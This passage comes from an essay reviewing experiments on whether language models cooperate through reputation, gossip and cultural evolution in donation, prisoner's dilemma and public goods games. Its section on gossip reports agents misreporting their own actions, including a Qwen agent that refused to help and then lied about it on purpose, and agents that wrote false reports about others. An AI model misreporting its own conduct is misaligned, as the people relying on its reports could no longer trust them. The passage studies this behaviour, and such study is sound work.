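In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, De Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) varied a partner's reputation independently of its behaviour. Models played 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a scripted partner. Before starting, they learned either that a questionnaire had shown the partner to be cooperative or competitive, or that nothing was known about it. The partner then followed either a generous strategy, which always rewards cooperation and forgives some defections, or an extortionate one, which cooperates just enough to keep the other player cooperating. After each round, a picture of the partner's face showed an emotional reaction.

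Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2 cooperated 62 per cent of the time with partners described as cooperative and 42 per cent with those described as competitive. Every reputation appeared equally often with every strategy and set of expressions, so the reputation must have caused the 20-point difference. The partner's strategy mattered much more, with models cooperating 91 per cent of the time with generous partners and 18 per cent with extortionate ones.

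The models behaved differently in the last round, when neither player could gain from future cooperation. With generous partners, Claude always cooperated and GPT-5.2 always defected. Gemini always cooperated if the partner had a good reputation. If the reputation was bad, it cooperated more when the partner's expressions were friendly. GPT-5.2 therefore seems to have cooperated in order to gain in later rounds, whereas Gemini rewarded a good reputation even when no rounds remained.

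These reputations describe a partner's general tendencies, not how the partner treated particular people. A model could use them to predict the partner's next move without judging whether the partner deserves help. The experiment shows that reputation influences models' choices, but it does not separate indirect reciprocity from prediction.

Experiments on direct reciprocity also show large differences between models. Leng and Yuan cite work by Akata and colleagues in which GPT-4 was selfish and unforgiving in repeated games, whereas *Nicer Than Humans* (Fontana, Pierri and Aiello, 2024) found that three other models rarely defected first. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models across 38 games and reports cooperation rates from 1.5 per cent for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5 per cent for Claude Opus 4.6. Cooperation also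 depends on instructions. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026), strategies that GPT-5.4 Mini generated with an aggressive attitude almost never cooperated, while its cooperative strategies always cooperated with one another. Tewolde and colleagues report that, in *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models* (Pal and colleagues, 2026), changing the chance of another round made little difference in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Repeated play raises cooperation, but apparently not because models carefully calculate the value of future encounters.

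### Do a model's choices match its verdicts?

Pires and colleagues tested models only as observers, and Tewolde and colleagues tested them only as players. *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, by Zhu, Lin and colleagues, comes closer to testing both roles in the same model, because its agents form reputations, share gossip and decide whether to cooperate. The paper mainly finds that this system increases indirect reciprocity and resists malicious newcomers. This result is about the whole group, so it does not establish whether each agent acts on its own judgments.

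Pires and colleagues tested both GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash as observers, and de Melo and colleagues tested both as players in an earlier round of their experiment, which allows a rough comparison. As observers, the two models relied on a recipient's bad reputation to almost the same extent when excusing a refusal.

The models differed widely in how much reputation affected their choices as players. De Melo and colleagues measured the share of variation in each model's choices that reputation explained, after setting aside variation due to the other factors. It was 66 per cent for GPT-4o and 14 per cent for Gemini, so two models with similar verdicts can give reputation very different weight when they act. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments defined reputation differently and the share also depends on how erratic a model's choices are. For people, the share was only 1.6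 per cent, partly because their choices varied much more for other reasons.

Some verdicts also allow a player either to help or to refuse, as simple standing does when the recipient is bad. Good recipients provide a clearer test, since nearly every model approves of helping them and disapproves of refusing. Llama 3.3 70B could also be tested with bad recipients, because helping them would usually contradict its verdicts.

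Even a clear mismatch between models' judgements and their choices could come from the instructions. Pires and colleagues asked for a moral opinion, while Tewolde and colleagues told models to maximise their own points. A model can call helping good and still defect because its task is to score highly. GPT-4o's choices are especially hard to interpret because it sometimes identified the action that would score the most points but chose at random to "stay unpredictable".

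People's choices do not always match their verdicts either, as the experiment by Tateishi and Imada showed.

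## Can a population of language models develop reputation-based cooperation?

The experiments so far tested models with the tendencies they had from training. Vallinder and Hughes let strategies change over time, with successful agents passing theirs on to newcomers. Their study, posted in December 2024 and presented in short form at AAMAS 2025, appears to be the first to let indirect reciprocity evolve among language models. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and GPT-4o, all since superseded by newer models. Only Claude's societies became more cooperative on average, though two of its five societies did not.

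### How the societies work

Each society consists of 12 agents that all run on the same model. It develops in five steps.

1. Each agent reads the rules, reasons briefly and writes a one-sentence strategy. A temperature of 0.8 adds enough chance for the same prompt to produce different strategies.
2. Each agent starts with 10 units and plays 12 rounds. In each round the agents pair off, and the donor in each pair can give up any amount of what it has. The recipient gets twice that amount. Donors and recipients swap roles every round.
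3. The richer half, six agents, survive.
4. Six new agents read the survivors' strategies and final scores, then modify this advice to write strategies of their own.
5. Survivors and newcomers play again from 10 units each, for ten generations in all.

This is a simple form of cultural evolution, in which behaviour spreads by learning from others. The prompt tells agents to maximise their final resources and says that the best-performing half will survive.

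Agents who receive in the last round tend to finish with higher scores. Each generation therefore plays the game twice, so that every agent receives in the last round of one game, and survival depends on an agent's average score across both games.

### What generosity is worth

If nobody gives, everyone finishes with 10 units. If every donor gives everything, the donors have nothing after round 1 and the recipients have 30 units each. In round 2 the recipients become donors and give all 30, which doubles to 60. The sum doubles each round, so after round 12 half the agents have 61,440 units each and the other half have none, an average of 30,720.

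The table shows the average when every donor gives the same share every time.

| Share given each time | Average final resources |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10 |
| 10% | 19 |
| 25% | 53 |
| 50% | 394 |
| 75% | about 3,480 |
| 100% | 30,720 |

Because gains compound, a moderate difference in generosity produces a large difference in wealth. A society whose members give three quarters ends up almost nine times as rich as one whose members give half.

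### What a donor knows

Suppose Ana is a donor in round 4 and her recipient is Ben. Her prompt shows how much each of them has and lists three earlier donations: the share of his resources that Ben gave Carla in round 3, the share Carla gave Dan in round 2, and the share Dan gave Eva in round 1. Ana sees only one of Ben's own decisions. She learns from the other two donations how Carla had behaved before Ben met her, and how Dan had behaved before Carla met him. A donor in round 1 knows nothing about the recipient's past, and the chain of donations reaches its full length in round 4.

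Vallinder and Hughes chose this as the least information that would allow justified punishment to emerge. Ana can see whether Ben was stingy and whether Carla had given him a reason to be, but nobody labels Ben good or bad. They also considered showing donors everyone's full history, but the models they tried informally could not use that much data.

Agents must sometimes meet a previous partner, contrary to the statement in the paper. Because roles alternate, the six agents who donate in odd rounds only meet the six who donate in even rounds. Over 12 rounds, each agent must therefore meet its partners twice on average. Perhaps the pairings only ensured that nobody donated to the same recipient twice. In any case, the donation prompt includes no record of Ana's own past encounters, so she has little chance to repay a particular partner.

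### Claude's societies grew richer, but not every time

Vallinder and Hughes ran five societies for each model. On average, Claude's societies finished far richer than Gemini's, which finished richer than GPT-4o's. In Vallinder and Hughes's conference abstract, the charts of individual runs have scales that go up to 6,000 units for Claude, 600 for Gemini and 40 for GPT-4o.

In Cognitive Revolution's *Claude Cooperates! Exploring Cultural Evolution in LLM Societies*, a podcast interview with the two researchers, the host put the final averages at roughly 3,000 to 5,000 for Claude, a couple of hundred for Gemini and practically zero for GPT-4o. (GPT-4o's average must have been at least 10, because every donation adds to the total.)

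The models differed less in generosity than in these final totals. A society where everyone always gave about three quarters would finish with 3,000 to 5,000 units, and one where everyone gave a little over 40 per cent would finish with about 200. By this rough conversion, Claude's agents were less than twice as generous as Gemini's, although their societies became more than ten times richer.

Results also varied between runs of the same model. Three of Claude's five societies developed cooperation and two did not. Some of Gemini's improved for several generations and then collapsed, while all five of GPT-4o's declined slightly from a low starting point. Vallinder and Hughes write that Claude "reliably generates cooperative communities", but "reliably" is too strong for three successes in five.

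The researchers suspect that a society needs a certain level of generosity at the start. In the first generation, Claude's two unsuccessful societies gave 44 and 47 per cent on average, and the three successful ones gave 50, 53 and 54 per cent. This is consistent with their suspicion, but even if early generosity made no difference, the two unsuccessful societies would be the two least generous by chance one time in ten.

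### How the strategies changed

Strategies became longer and more detailed in all three models, especially in Claude. The table summarises one randomly chosen strategy from the first generation and one from the last.

| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Give 40% at first, then the average of the three donations in the chain, within limits of 10% and 70% | Give 62% at first, then a weighted average of the chain plus 19 points, within limits of 28% and 89%; give less if the recipient gave under 24% |
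| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Give a moderate amount, then adjust to the behaviour of the recipient and the recipient's partner | Much the same, with more weight on the recipient and some forgiveness |
| GPT-4o | Give 20% at first, then 10 points more or less depending on whether the recipient gave over 50% | Give 6% at first, add 7 points if anyone in the chain gave over 50%, subtract 4 if anyone gave under 25%, within limits of 6% and 42% |

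If everyone followed Claude's later strategy, the extra 19 points would make each donor give more than the donations in the chain, and within a few rounds everyone would be giving the maximum of 89 per cent. Under GPT-4o's later strategy, donors raise their gifts only after seeing someone give more than 50 per cent, but the strategy never allows a gift above 42 per cent. A society that used only this strategy would therefore stay at 6 per cent, and its members would finish with about 14 units each.

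Vallinder and Hughes say that Claude's agents developed increasingly intricate ways to punish free riders, partly by using information about how the recipient's partner had treated others. The later Claude strategy uses that information, but not to recognise justified defection. Suppose Ben gave Carla 30 per cent. Under this strategy, Ana gives Ben about 15 points more if Carla had given 80 per cent than if she had given nothing. Recognising justified defection would require the reverse, because Ben had a better excuse for being stingy if Carla had been stingy herself. If Ben gave less than 24 per cent, Ana's gift depends only on his, so Carla's behaviour can't excuse him, though he gets 25 per cent even if he gave nothing.

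Another of Claude's last-generation strategies comes closer. It adds 8 points if the donations in the chain are rising and subtracts 8 if they are falling, so a modest gift to a stingy partner can earn more than the same gift to a generous one. But it also relies mainly on the recipient's latest gift.

When Vallinder and Hughes showed donors only the recipient's latest donation, cooperation grew less in Claude's societies, and Gemini's weak upward trend disappeared. They suggest that the longer chain might allow more complex norms or simply show donors how generous people are in general. Claude's printed strategies fit the second explanation better, since they mostly average the chain. Changing the multiplier on donations from 2 to 1.5 or 3 made no qualitative difference to any model.

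### When agents could punish

In a second version of the experiment, donors could also spend some of their resources to take away twice as much from the recipient. For each unit the donor spends on this costly punishment, the two players lose three units in total, but experiments with people have shown that the option can support cooperation.

Claude's societies became richer on average when agents could punish one another, and more of them improved over the generations. Gemini's became much poorer because its agents punished in 14.29 per cent of encounters. GPT-4o's agents punished in 1.65 per cent of encounters, and their results changed little.

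Claude's agents punished in only 0.06 per cent of encounters. The experiment had 3,600 encounters (five societies, ten generations, 12 rounds and six encounters a round), or 7,200 if both games in each generation count. The agents therefore punished someone only two to four times in total, too rarely for the punishments themselves to explain the extra wealth. The threat of punishment might explain it, since the prompt included a warning that others could punish them too. The extra wealth could also easily be due to chance, because there were only five societies and results differed so much between runs.

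### Did the agents have a reason to cooperate?

Zhu and colleagues object that the experiment gives donors centralized access to other agents' records, and that cooperation is not an equilibrium in a game of fixed length. A selfish agent who knows which round is last will refuse to help in it. Helping in the second-to-last round therefore brings no reward either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round.

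That reasoning requires agents to know when the game ends, and Vallinder and Hughes did not tell them. Some of Claude's strategies suggest that the agents expected a longer game. One agent planned to raise its donations until round 15 and lower them afterwards, although the game ended after round 12. The agent that wrote the strategy in the table planned to give 7 points more in the final 14 per cent of rounds, which it had no way to identify.

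When Zhu and colleagues told the models how long a game would last, reasoning models mostly refused to help, while some ordinary chat models still cooperated.

The objection about records is harder to answer because every donor in these societies gets accurate information about strangers without spending any resources, and no one can lie about what happened. The results therefore apply to agents with something like a central rating system.

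### Selection or the model's own disposition?

Selection in this experiment takes place only within each society. Every society loses six of its 12 agents, so a rich society has no advantage over a poor one. An agent that gives nothing while the others give freely will finish among the richest and pass on its strategy. For selection to increase generosity, donors must therefore treat stingy agents badly enough that those agents finish poorer than generous ones.

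Vallinder and Hughes examined which agents survived in each model's most successful run. More generous agents had the advantage in six generations of Claude's run but in only two of GPT-4o's. The researchers call the effect in Claude's run quite weak, and six generations out of ten is close to what chance would produce.

The other possibility is that Claude makes strategies more generous whenever it rewrites them. New agents in Claude's best run were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while those in GPT-4o's were often less generous. Average giving in these runs rose by 4.35 per cent per generation for Claude and fell by 1.65 per cent for GPT-4o. Such a bias could produce both trends without selection, and Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they did not rule it out.

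A control without selection would help to separate the two. Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, used one in a different experiment, where 20 copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6, differing only in their standing instructions, solved arithmetic problems. When an agent went bankrupt, a new agent with a rewritten version of a profitable agent's instructions replaced it. In a market that penalised wrong answers, accuracy rose from 37 to 94 per cent over 25 rounds. In the control, the experimenters removed agents at random and rewrote the instructions of randomly chosen agents for the replacements, and accuracy still rose from 38 to 67 per cent.

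With only ten runs, the rise in the control was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. But it was half as large as the rise in the market, so rewriting alone may change a population substantially. The bias could be stronger in the donor game, because new agents there are told the goal and shown which strategies scored well, whereas Pilgrim and colleagues told their agents nothing about payment. Choosing the survivors at random in the donor game would show how much of Claude's improvement remained, but no one seems to have tried this.

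Vallinder told the Cognitive Revolution podcast about some informal tests of what affects a model's disposition to cooperate. GPT-4o cooperated readily when the prompt told it to, but hints about future rewards for cooperation had surprisingly little effect. Cooperation rose much more when all the GPT-4o agents were given the same personality profile, one he expected to favour cooperation. Even then, he did not see cooperation increase over the generations. The factors that make agents generous at first may therefore differ from those that make cooperation grow.

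### Evolution with newer models

No one seems to have published a rerun of these societies with models from 2025 or 2026. A rerun would not be expensive, since Vallinder and Hughes released their code and a single run cost them $10.21 with Claude, $6.90 with GPT-4o and 9 cents with Gemini. Later studies have put newer models under selection, but in other games.

*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* used the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each model wrote 25 aggressive, 25 cooperative and 25 neutral strategies. Simulated populations of 12 agents then began with four agents of each attitude, and attitudes that scored well spread until one took over. The strategies stayed fixed throughout, so biased rewriting could not affect the outcome.

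With the standard prompt, aggressive agents took over in 2 per cent of runs for Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, and in 14 per cent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.4 Mini was the most cooperative of the four. Its cooperative agents took over in 53 per cent of runs, and in 70 per cent after the model had criticised and revised its own strategies. By contrast, GPT-4o, an earlier OpenAI model, came last in the donor game.

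The result depended on favourable conditions. When eight of the 12 agents began as aggressive and one action in ten went wrong at random, aggressive agents took over in 52 to 63 per cent of runs, compared with the 67 per cent expected by chance. The experiment also relied on direct reciprocity, because the same two players met for 1,000 rounds. GPT-5.4 Mini might rank differently if it had to judge strangers by their records. In one of the mixed populations that Tewolde and colleagues simulated, better performers eventually displaced models including GPT-4o.

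Cooperative agents also did well in *Why Are We Moral?* (2025), a survival simulation in which each agent had a fixed moral character. Selfish agents fared badly in every setting, and when resources were scarce they sometimes killed one another pre-emptively. Agents who helped everyone were among the most stable survivors, partly because other agents could not misread their behaviour and their reputations settled quickly. Because the simulation assigned the characters, it shows which ones survive but not whether models would develop them.

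Cooperation did much worse in large groups without reputations. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini write strategies under either a collective or a selfish instruction. The researchers then simulated 512 users who tended to copy the model and instruction of users with higher payoffs. Agents could see how many others had cooperated in the previous round, but not who.

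In a public goods game with groups of four, 40 per cent of users ended up with the collective instruction, and the population achieved 65 per cent of the possible gain from cooperation. In groups of 64, those figures fell to 11 and 4 per cent. Contributors also got back less in the larger groups. Because contributions doubled in value in both cases, each unit contributed returned half a unit to the contributor in a group of four, but only about 0.03 in a group of 64. Selfish instructions also dominated the groups of 64 in two other games, about preventing a shared disaster and harvesting a common resource.

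These agents had no way to single out a free rider. Willis and colleagues suggest adding reputations or communication for large groups but did not test either.

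## Does gossip help models cooperate when they cannot see everything?

Vallinder and Hughes gave every donor an accurate record of a stranger's conduct. In Zhu and colleagues' study, agents knew only what happened in their own encounters and what other agents told everyone. Allowing this public gossip raised average cooperation across eight models from under 6 per cent to 86 per cent. The effect depended on the agents expecting the game to continue and, for most models, on their interpreting one another's comments in the same way.

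### When a selfish player should help

In the theory's version of the donation game, no two players meet twice, so Ben can never repay Ana. Players alternate between donating and receiving. Each player cares only about her own total payoff, in which later payoffs count for less. A unit received next round is worth γ units now, and a unit received the round after that is worth γ², where γ is the discount factor.

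If the players know which round is the last, selfish players refuse in every round, by the same backward reasoning that Zhu and colleagues used to criticize Vallinder and Hughes. Making the game endless does not change this by itself. If only Ana and Ben see what Ana does, nobody she meets later can know about it, so she saves 1 by refusing and loses nothing.

Now suppose that everyone sees every action and follows a harsh rule: help as long as nobody has ever refused, and after a single refusal by anyone, never help again. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If Ana helps, she pays c now, receives b next round, pays c again the round after, and so on. Her total is

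−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c) / (1 − γ²).

If she refuses, she gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Helping is at least as good as refusing when

γ ≥ c/b.

With b = 5 and c = 1, the threshold for γ is 0.2. At γ = 0.99, the value in most of the experiments, helping is worth about 198 units to Ana. At 0.5 it is worth 2, and at 0.1 it is worth −0.51, so she should refuse. The condition resembles Nowak and Sigmund's q > c/b, except that the future benefit shrinks here because Ana has to wait for it, rather than because the next donor may not know her record.

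Universal defection is also an equilibrium for every value of γ, so the theory shows that selfish players can sustain cooperation, but not that they will.

With gossip, only the recipient sees what the donor does, and she broadcasts a message about the donor to everyone. Zhu and colleagues argue that cooperation can still be an equilibrium at the same threshold. In their proof, recipients report truthfully, and donors help anyone whom no recipient has reported for refusing. A recipient's report affects only how others treat the donor, so she gains nothing by either lying or telling the truth.

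The strategy in this proof has the same flaw as image scoring. If someone has reported Ben for refusing, Ana is supposed to refuse him, but he then truthfully reports her and she loses all future help. She would do better to help him, which lowers her payoff by only 1. Zhu and colleagues claim a subgame-perfect equilibrium, but that requires the strategy to be each player's best choice in every situation that could arise, including after someone has made a mistake, and here it is not Ana's best choice. A rule that excuses refusals to help a known defector, like the one in the proof by Tewolde and colleagues, avoids this problem.

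### How ALIGN works

Zhu and colleagues call their system ALIGN, for Agentic Linguistic Gossip Network. Each agent has an action module, which decides whether to help, and a gossip module, which comments on how others behaved. Both are prompts to the same language model.

1. The program pairs a donor with a recipient. The donor's action module receives the recipient's name and resources, the donor's memory of its own encounters and a public log of all earlier comments.
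2. The donor helps or refuses, and gives a short justification.
3. The recipient's gossip module chooses one of five tones (praising, neutral, mocking, complaint or criticism) and writes a message of fewer than 150 words.
4. The message goes into the log, which every agent can read.
5. Both agents reflect on how to serve their own interests better, and add the reflection to their memories.

The prompts describe the agent as self-interested, far-sighted and rational, and do not tell it to cooperate. In the main experiments, they also include a brief lesson in game theory, with instructions to check whether changing its action would raise its total payoff.

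Nine agents played the donation game with b = 5 and c = 1. In the "endless" version, they read that rounds would continue indefinitely, but the game stopped after 36 encounters, when every pair had met once. By then each agent had been the donor four times and the recipient four times. Zhu and colleagues ran each condition five times.

### What gossip changed

The table shows the percentage of the time that donors helped. The game is endless in every column except the fourth, and γ is 0.99 in every column except the last. Cooperation can be an equilibrium only in the third column, where the game is endless, the agents gossip and future payoffs matter to them.

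| Model | No gossip | Gossip | Gossip, known last round | Gossip, γ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 36 | 99 | 96 | 100 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 0 | 94 | 0 | 27 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 8 | 60 | 0 | 50 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0 | 94 | 54 | 24 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 0 | 73 | 0 | 52 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 0 | 69 | 0 | 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 0 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| o4-mini | 0 | 98 | 2 | 1 |

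Gossip raised cooperation in every model, though the size of the increase is uncertain for Gemini and Qwen, whose standard errors exceed 20 percentage points. The gossip prompts also include a warning to donors that a permanent public message about them may affect how others treat them, which could account for part of the increase. The warning cannot explain all of it, because the same warning appears in the game with a known last round, where five of the eight models never helped.

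DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini follow the theory most closely. They almost always help when helping can benefit the donor and almost never help otherwise. At γ = 0.5, above the threshold, DeepSeek-V3.1 helped 80 per cent of the time and o4-mini 97 per cent. In one justification at that γ, DeepSeek-V3.1 valued helping at about 2 and refusing at about −0.33. Both calculations are correct. The first matches the formula, and the second is what a donor would get by refusing once and then helping in every later turn while nobody helped her.

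GPT-4o Mini did not respond to the incentives. With gossip, it helped in at least 96 per cent of encounters, even when the future hardly counted or the game was about to end. Llama 4 Maverick's results are harder to interpret, because its cooperation rate fell from 24 per cent at γ = 0.1 to 1 per cent at 0.5, then rose to 94 per cent at 0.99.

Results in three other games were more mixed. In a prisoner's dilemma with changing partners, gossip raised DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's cooperation from 0 to 100 per cent, but Llama's only from 0 to 17 per cent. GPT-4o Mini already cooperated 91 per cent of the time without gossip. In an investment game, where one agent entrusts resources to another and the amount triples, DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner invested nothing without gossip and 70 per cent of its resources with it. Kimi K2 invested nothing either way.

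The last game was a market with six sellers and six buyers, in which buyers could post reviews. Sellers saved 1 unit per sale by supplying low quality, and they never met the same buyer twice. For DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, reviews raised the share of high-quality goods from 11 to 99 per cent. But o4-mini supplied high quality 82 per cent of the time even without reviews, when it had nothing to gain from it. So o4-mini departed from the theory in the market, though it had followed it closely in the donation game.

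Zhu and colleagues also tested the system without the lesson in game theory and without reflection. Neither part was essential to the effect, though removing either one changed how some models behaved. Without the lesson, GPT-4o Mini, o4-mini and the two DeepSeek versions still helped at least 98 per cent of the time. Gemini's cooperation rose from 60 to 91 per cent, while Llama's fell from 94 to 58 and Kimi K2's from 73 to 46. Without reflection, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 never helped, but the other six models helped at least 97 per cent of the time.

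### Persistent defectors and false gossip

Zhu and colleagues added an agent that always refused to help and never commented on anyone. The other agents helped it less and less as reports of its refusals accumulated. Models mostly responded to its behaviour with negative comments, and reasoning models criticised it more strongly than chat models.

This test leaves out the hardest case for a reputation system, in which someone reports an agent for refusing to cooperate with a defector. When Ana refuses to cooperate with the persistent defector, the defector is the only witness and doesn't report her. Her refusal never reaches the log, so it cannot damage her reputation. The experiment shows that agents can isolate a defector, but not whether they would excuse Ana if someone reported her refusal.

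In a second test, two agents always refused to help, praised each other and falsely accused everyone else. With most models, the ordinary agents still earned more than these two. Public gossip gives an honest agent some protection because it can recognise a false report about its own conduct. Zhu and colleagues also attribute the result to agents checking the log against their own experience.

Agents wrote some false reports that nobody had planted. A Gemini agent praised a donor for cooperating just after the donor had refused to help, and a Qwen agent condemned a donor for refusing when it had given. Cooperation was often high despite such messages, so gossip does not have to be perfectly accurate to support cooperation.

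Gossip worked less well when donors could also report on themselves. Cooperation held up in five models, but it fell from 94 to 15 per cent in Llama, from 73 to 22 in Kimi K2 and from 69 to 0 in Qwen, so Zhu and colleagues' description of cooperation as robust to this change fits only some of the models. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner always helped and always told the truth. Llama helped in 15 per cent of cases and reported its own action truthfully in the same share, as would happen if it always claimed to have helped. One Qwen agent refused to help in the first round and lied about it. In its justification, it acknowledged that the recipient would contradict it, but argued that later donors might not know whom to believe.

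### Comments or labels?

The theory of indirect reciprocity usually treats reputation as either good or bad. To test whether agents need more than that, Zhu and colleagues replaced the comments with a single digit, 1 or 0. In one version, the prompt defined 1 as approval and 0 as a warning, while in the other it left the digits undefined. The table compares cooperation rates, in per cent, in the endless game with γ = 0.99.

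| Model | Open comments | Labels with an agreed meaning | Labels without one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Mini | 99 | 100 | 99 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94 | 100 | 87 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60 | 47 | 26 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 94 | 81 | 10 |
| Kimi K2 Instruct | 73 | 56 | 3 |
| Qwen3 235B Instruct | 69 | 36 | 19 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100 | 100 | 82 |
| o4-mini | 98 | 99 | 20 |
| Average | 86 | 77 | 43 |

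Zhu and colleagues conclude that labels cannot fully replace comments, but the evidence for this is weak. Four models cooperated at least as much with agreed labels as with comments, and the drops in the other four could be partly chance, since each condition had only five runs. Cooperation fell far more when the digits used as labels had no agreed meaning. In that condition, o4-mini's output included the argument that the digits could not enforce reciprocity, so helping would bring no reliable reward. Praise and criticism may work well mainly because models learned in training what these words mean. Zhu and colleagues also suggest that cooperation may partly rely on such prior knowledge.

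All these agents read the same log, so ALIGN does not test gossip that reaches only a few listeners. It removes the central record of actions but still stores opinions centrally. Giving every agent the entire log would become impractical in a large population, so Zhu and colleagues propose retrieving only the messages about the current partner.

### Scores and the choice of partners

In *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (multi-agent systems), Ren, Fu and colleagues (2025) also let agents choose whom to deal with. Agents in their system, RepuNet, update reputation scores after encounters and gossip, then use the scores to decide whether to keep a connection. A defector may lose all its partners, whereas in ALIGN it always gets a partner but may receive no help.

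In a prisoner's dilemma, agents with RepuNet sustained higher rates of cooperation than agents without it. Agents with good reputations formed dense clusters and cut off those with bad reputations. Without RepuNet, connections remained sparse and loose. In another scenario, 90 per cent of gossip was positive, and agents who were mentioned more often had better reputations. Ren and colleagues contrast this with human gossip, which is more negative. ALIGN's agents criticised more readily, perhaps because the prompt requires them to comment on every encounter, including those in which they receive nothing.

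Zhu and colleagues object that RepuNet starts with some altruists in the population, agents that help even when nobody else does. RepuNet's results can therefore show that reputation protects cooperation once some agents are willing to help, but not that selfish agents would begin to cooperate. ALIGN's agents began to cooperate without any altruists being added, but every agent in a group ran on the same model, and GPT-4o Mini behaved much like an altruist anyway.

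### Do reasoning models cooperate less?

Two earlier studies found that models that reason before answering cooperate less. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) compared four pairs of models, each pair from one company. Each model made 100 choices in each game. In the public goods game, four players each had 100 points to keep or contribute. Contributions were doubled and split equally among the four, so a contributor got back half of what she gave. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player could give 100 points to a partner, who received 200. The table shows the percentage of cooperative choices reported in the preprint, which was later presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP.

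| Models (without and with reasoning) | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, o1 | 95 → 16 | 96 → 20 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, Flash Thinking | 96 → 3 | 100 → 2 |
| DeepSeek V3, R1 | 3 → 0 | 23 → 0 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with extended thinking | 100 → 96 | 99 → 93 |

The paired models may differ in more than reasoning, so Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o write out its reasoning in a set number of steps. Its contributions in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent with one step to 33 per cent with 15. Asking it to reflect on its first answer and choose again lowered contributions by a similar amount.

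In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), groups of seven agents played a public goods game for 15 rounds. Each agent had 20 tokens a round and first chose between two institutions, one of which let members pay to reward or punish one another. Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people gave in an earlier experiment, and the other three ordinary chat models gave 13.7 to 14.9. The reasoning models gave less, from 5.4 for o1-mini to 12.6 for o3-mini at its highest reasoning setting. But o3-mini gave more as its reasoning increased, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. The last figure comes from a single run, so this is only weak evidence that more reasoning does not always mean less cooperation.

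Zhu and colleagues reply that reasoning models are more sensitive to incentives, so they look selfish where cooperation does not benefit them. Li and Shirado's results mostly fit this reply. Their main games consisted of a single choice, and the prompt described any future interaction as uncertain. Keeping the points is always better on the stated payoffs alone. A model that follows incentives should therefore defect in those games and cooperate in ALIGN, and o1 and o4-mini did roughly that. In the experiment by Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues, agents could see past contributions, but their names changed every round, so nobody could build up a reputation. Rewards and punishments could still make contributing worthwhile within a round, so it is less clear whether that experiment fits the reply.

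DeepSeek-V3.1 provides the cleanest comparison because Zhu and colleagues tested it with and without its reasoning mode. In the donation game with gossip, reasoning lowered cooperation from 27 to 0 per cent at γ = 0.1, where helping cannot benefit the helper, and raised it from 94 to 100 per cent at γ = 0.99, where it can. In the endless prisoner's dilemma with gossip, reasoning raised cooperation from 68 to 100 per cent. The broader comparison between reasoning and chat models is less reliable because Zhu and colleagues count Kimi K2 and Qwen3 as reasoning models but tested their "Instruct" versions, which usually answer without a long reasoning stage.

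Willingness to punish may follow the same logic. Li and Shirado found that o1 paid to punish someone who had taken points from a third person in 59 of 100 trials, compared with 98 for GPT-4o. In ALIGN's donation game, reasoning models criticised defectors more than chat models did, but there criticism costs nothing and may deter future refusals. (DeepSeek's reasoning model was an exception in Li and Shirado's test. It punished in all 100 trials.)

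Incentives do not fully explain which models cooperate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet kept cooperating with extended thinking switched on, even though it lost points, and DeepSeek V3 hardly cooperated even without reasoning. A company's training can apparently matter more than whether a model reasons. The instructions also differed between studies. Zhu and colleagues told agents to maximise their own long-term payoff, so a model that helped when it could not gain was failing at its task. Li and Shirado set no goal, so the same choice in their study could be generous.

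Models can also fail to cooperate in repeated games. Li and Shirado had groups of four models play ten rounds of the public goods game without telling them in advance that it would be repeated. Groups of only o1 contributed about 20 per cent of the time throughout, although all four would have earned more if they had all contributed. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than GPT-4o by free-riding, but GPT-4o then contributed less, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. If o1 was following its incentives, it failed to infer that the game would continue or failed to predict that the others would respond to its choices.

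Models may fail to cooperate even when they know the game will probably continue, as often happened in CoopEval when partners changed. ALIGN offered more favourable conditions for cooperation. Its benefit was five times the cost, compared with twice in CoopEval, and its discount factor was 0.99, compared with an 80 per cent chance of another round. Its agents also received explicit praise and blame rather than only lists of actions and payoffs.

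## What makes cooperation stable when groups are larger than two?

In the donation game, Ana can refuse to help Ben without harming anyone else. But in a group project, her contribution benefits everyone, so she can't withhold it from Ben, who has a bad reputation, without also withholding it from Carla, who has a good one. Wei and colleagues worked out which norms keep cooperation stable despite this problem. Their theory describes an infinitely large population of mathematical strategies, not language models. The most robust norms share a rule called "all good, help; one bad, halt". The theory assumes that everyone agrees on reputations, and an earlier model of larger groups with private opinions favours more tolerance.

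### The public goods game

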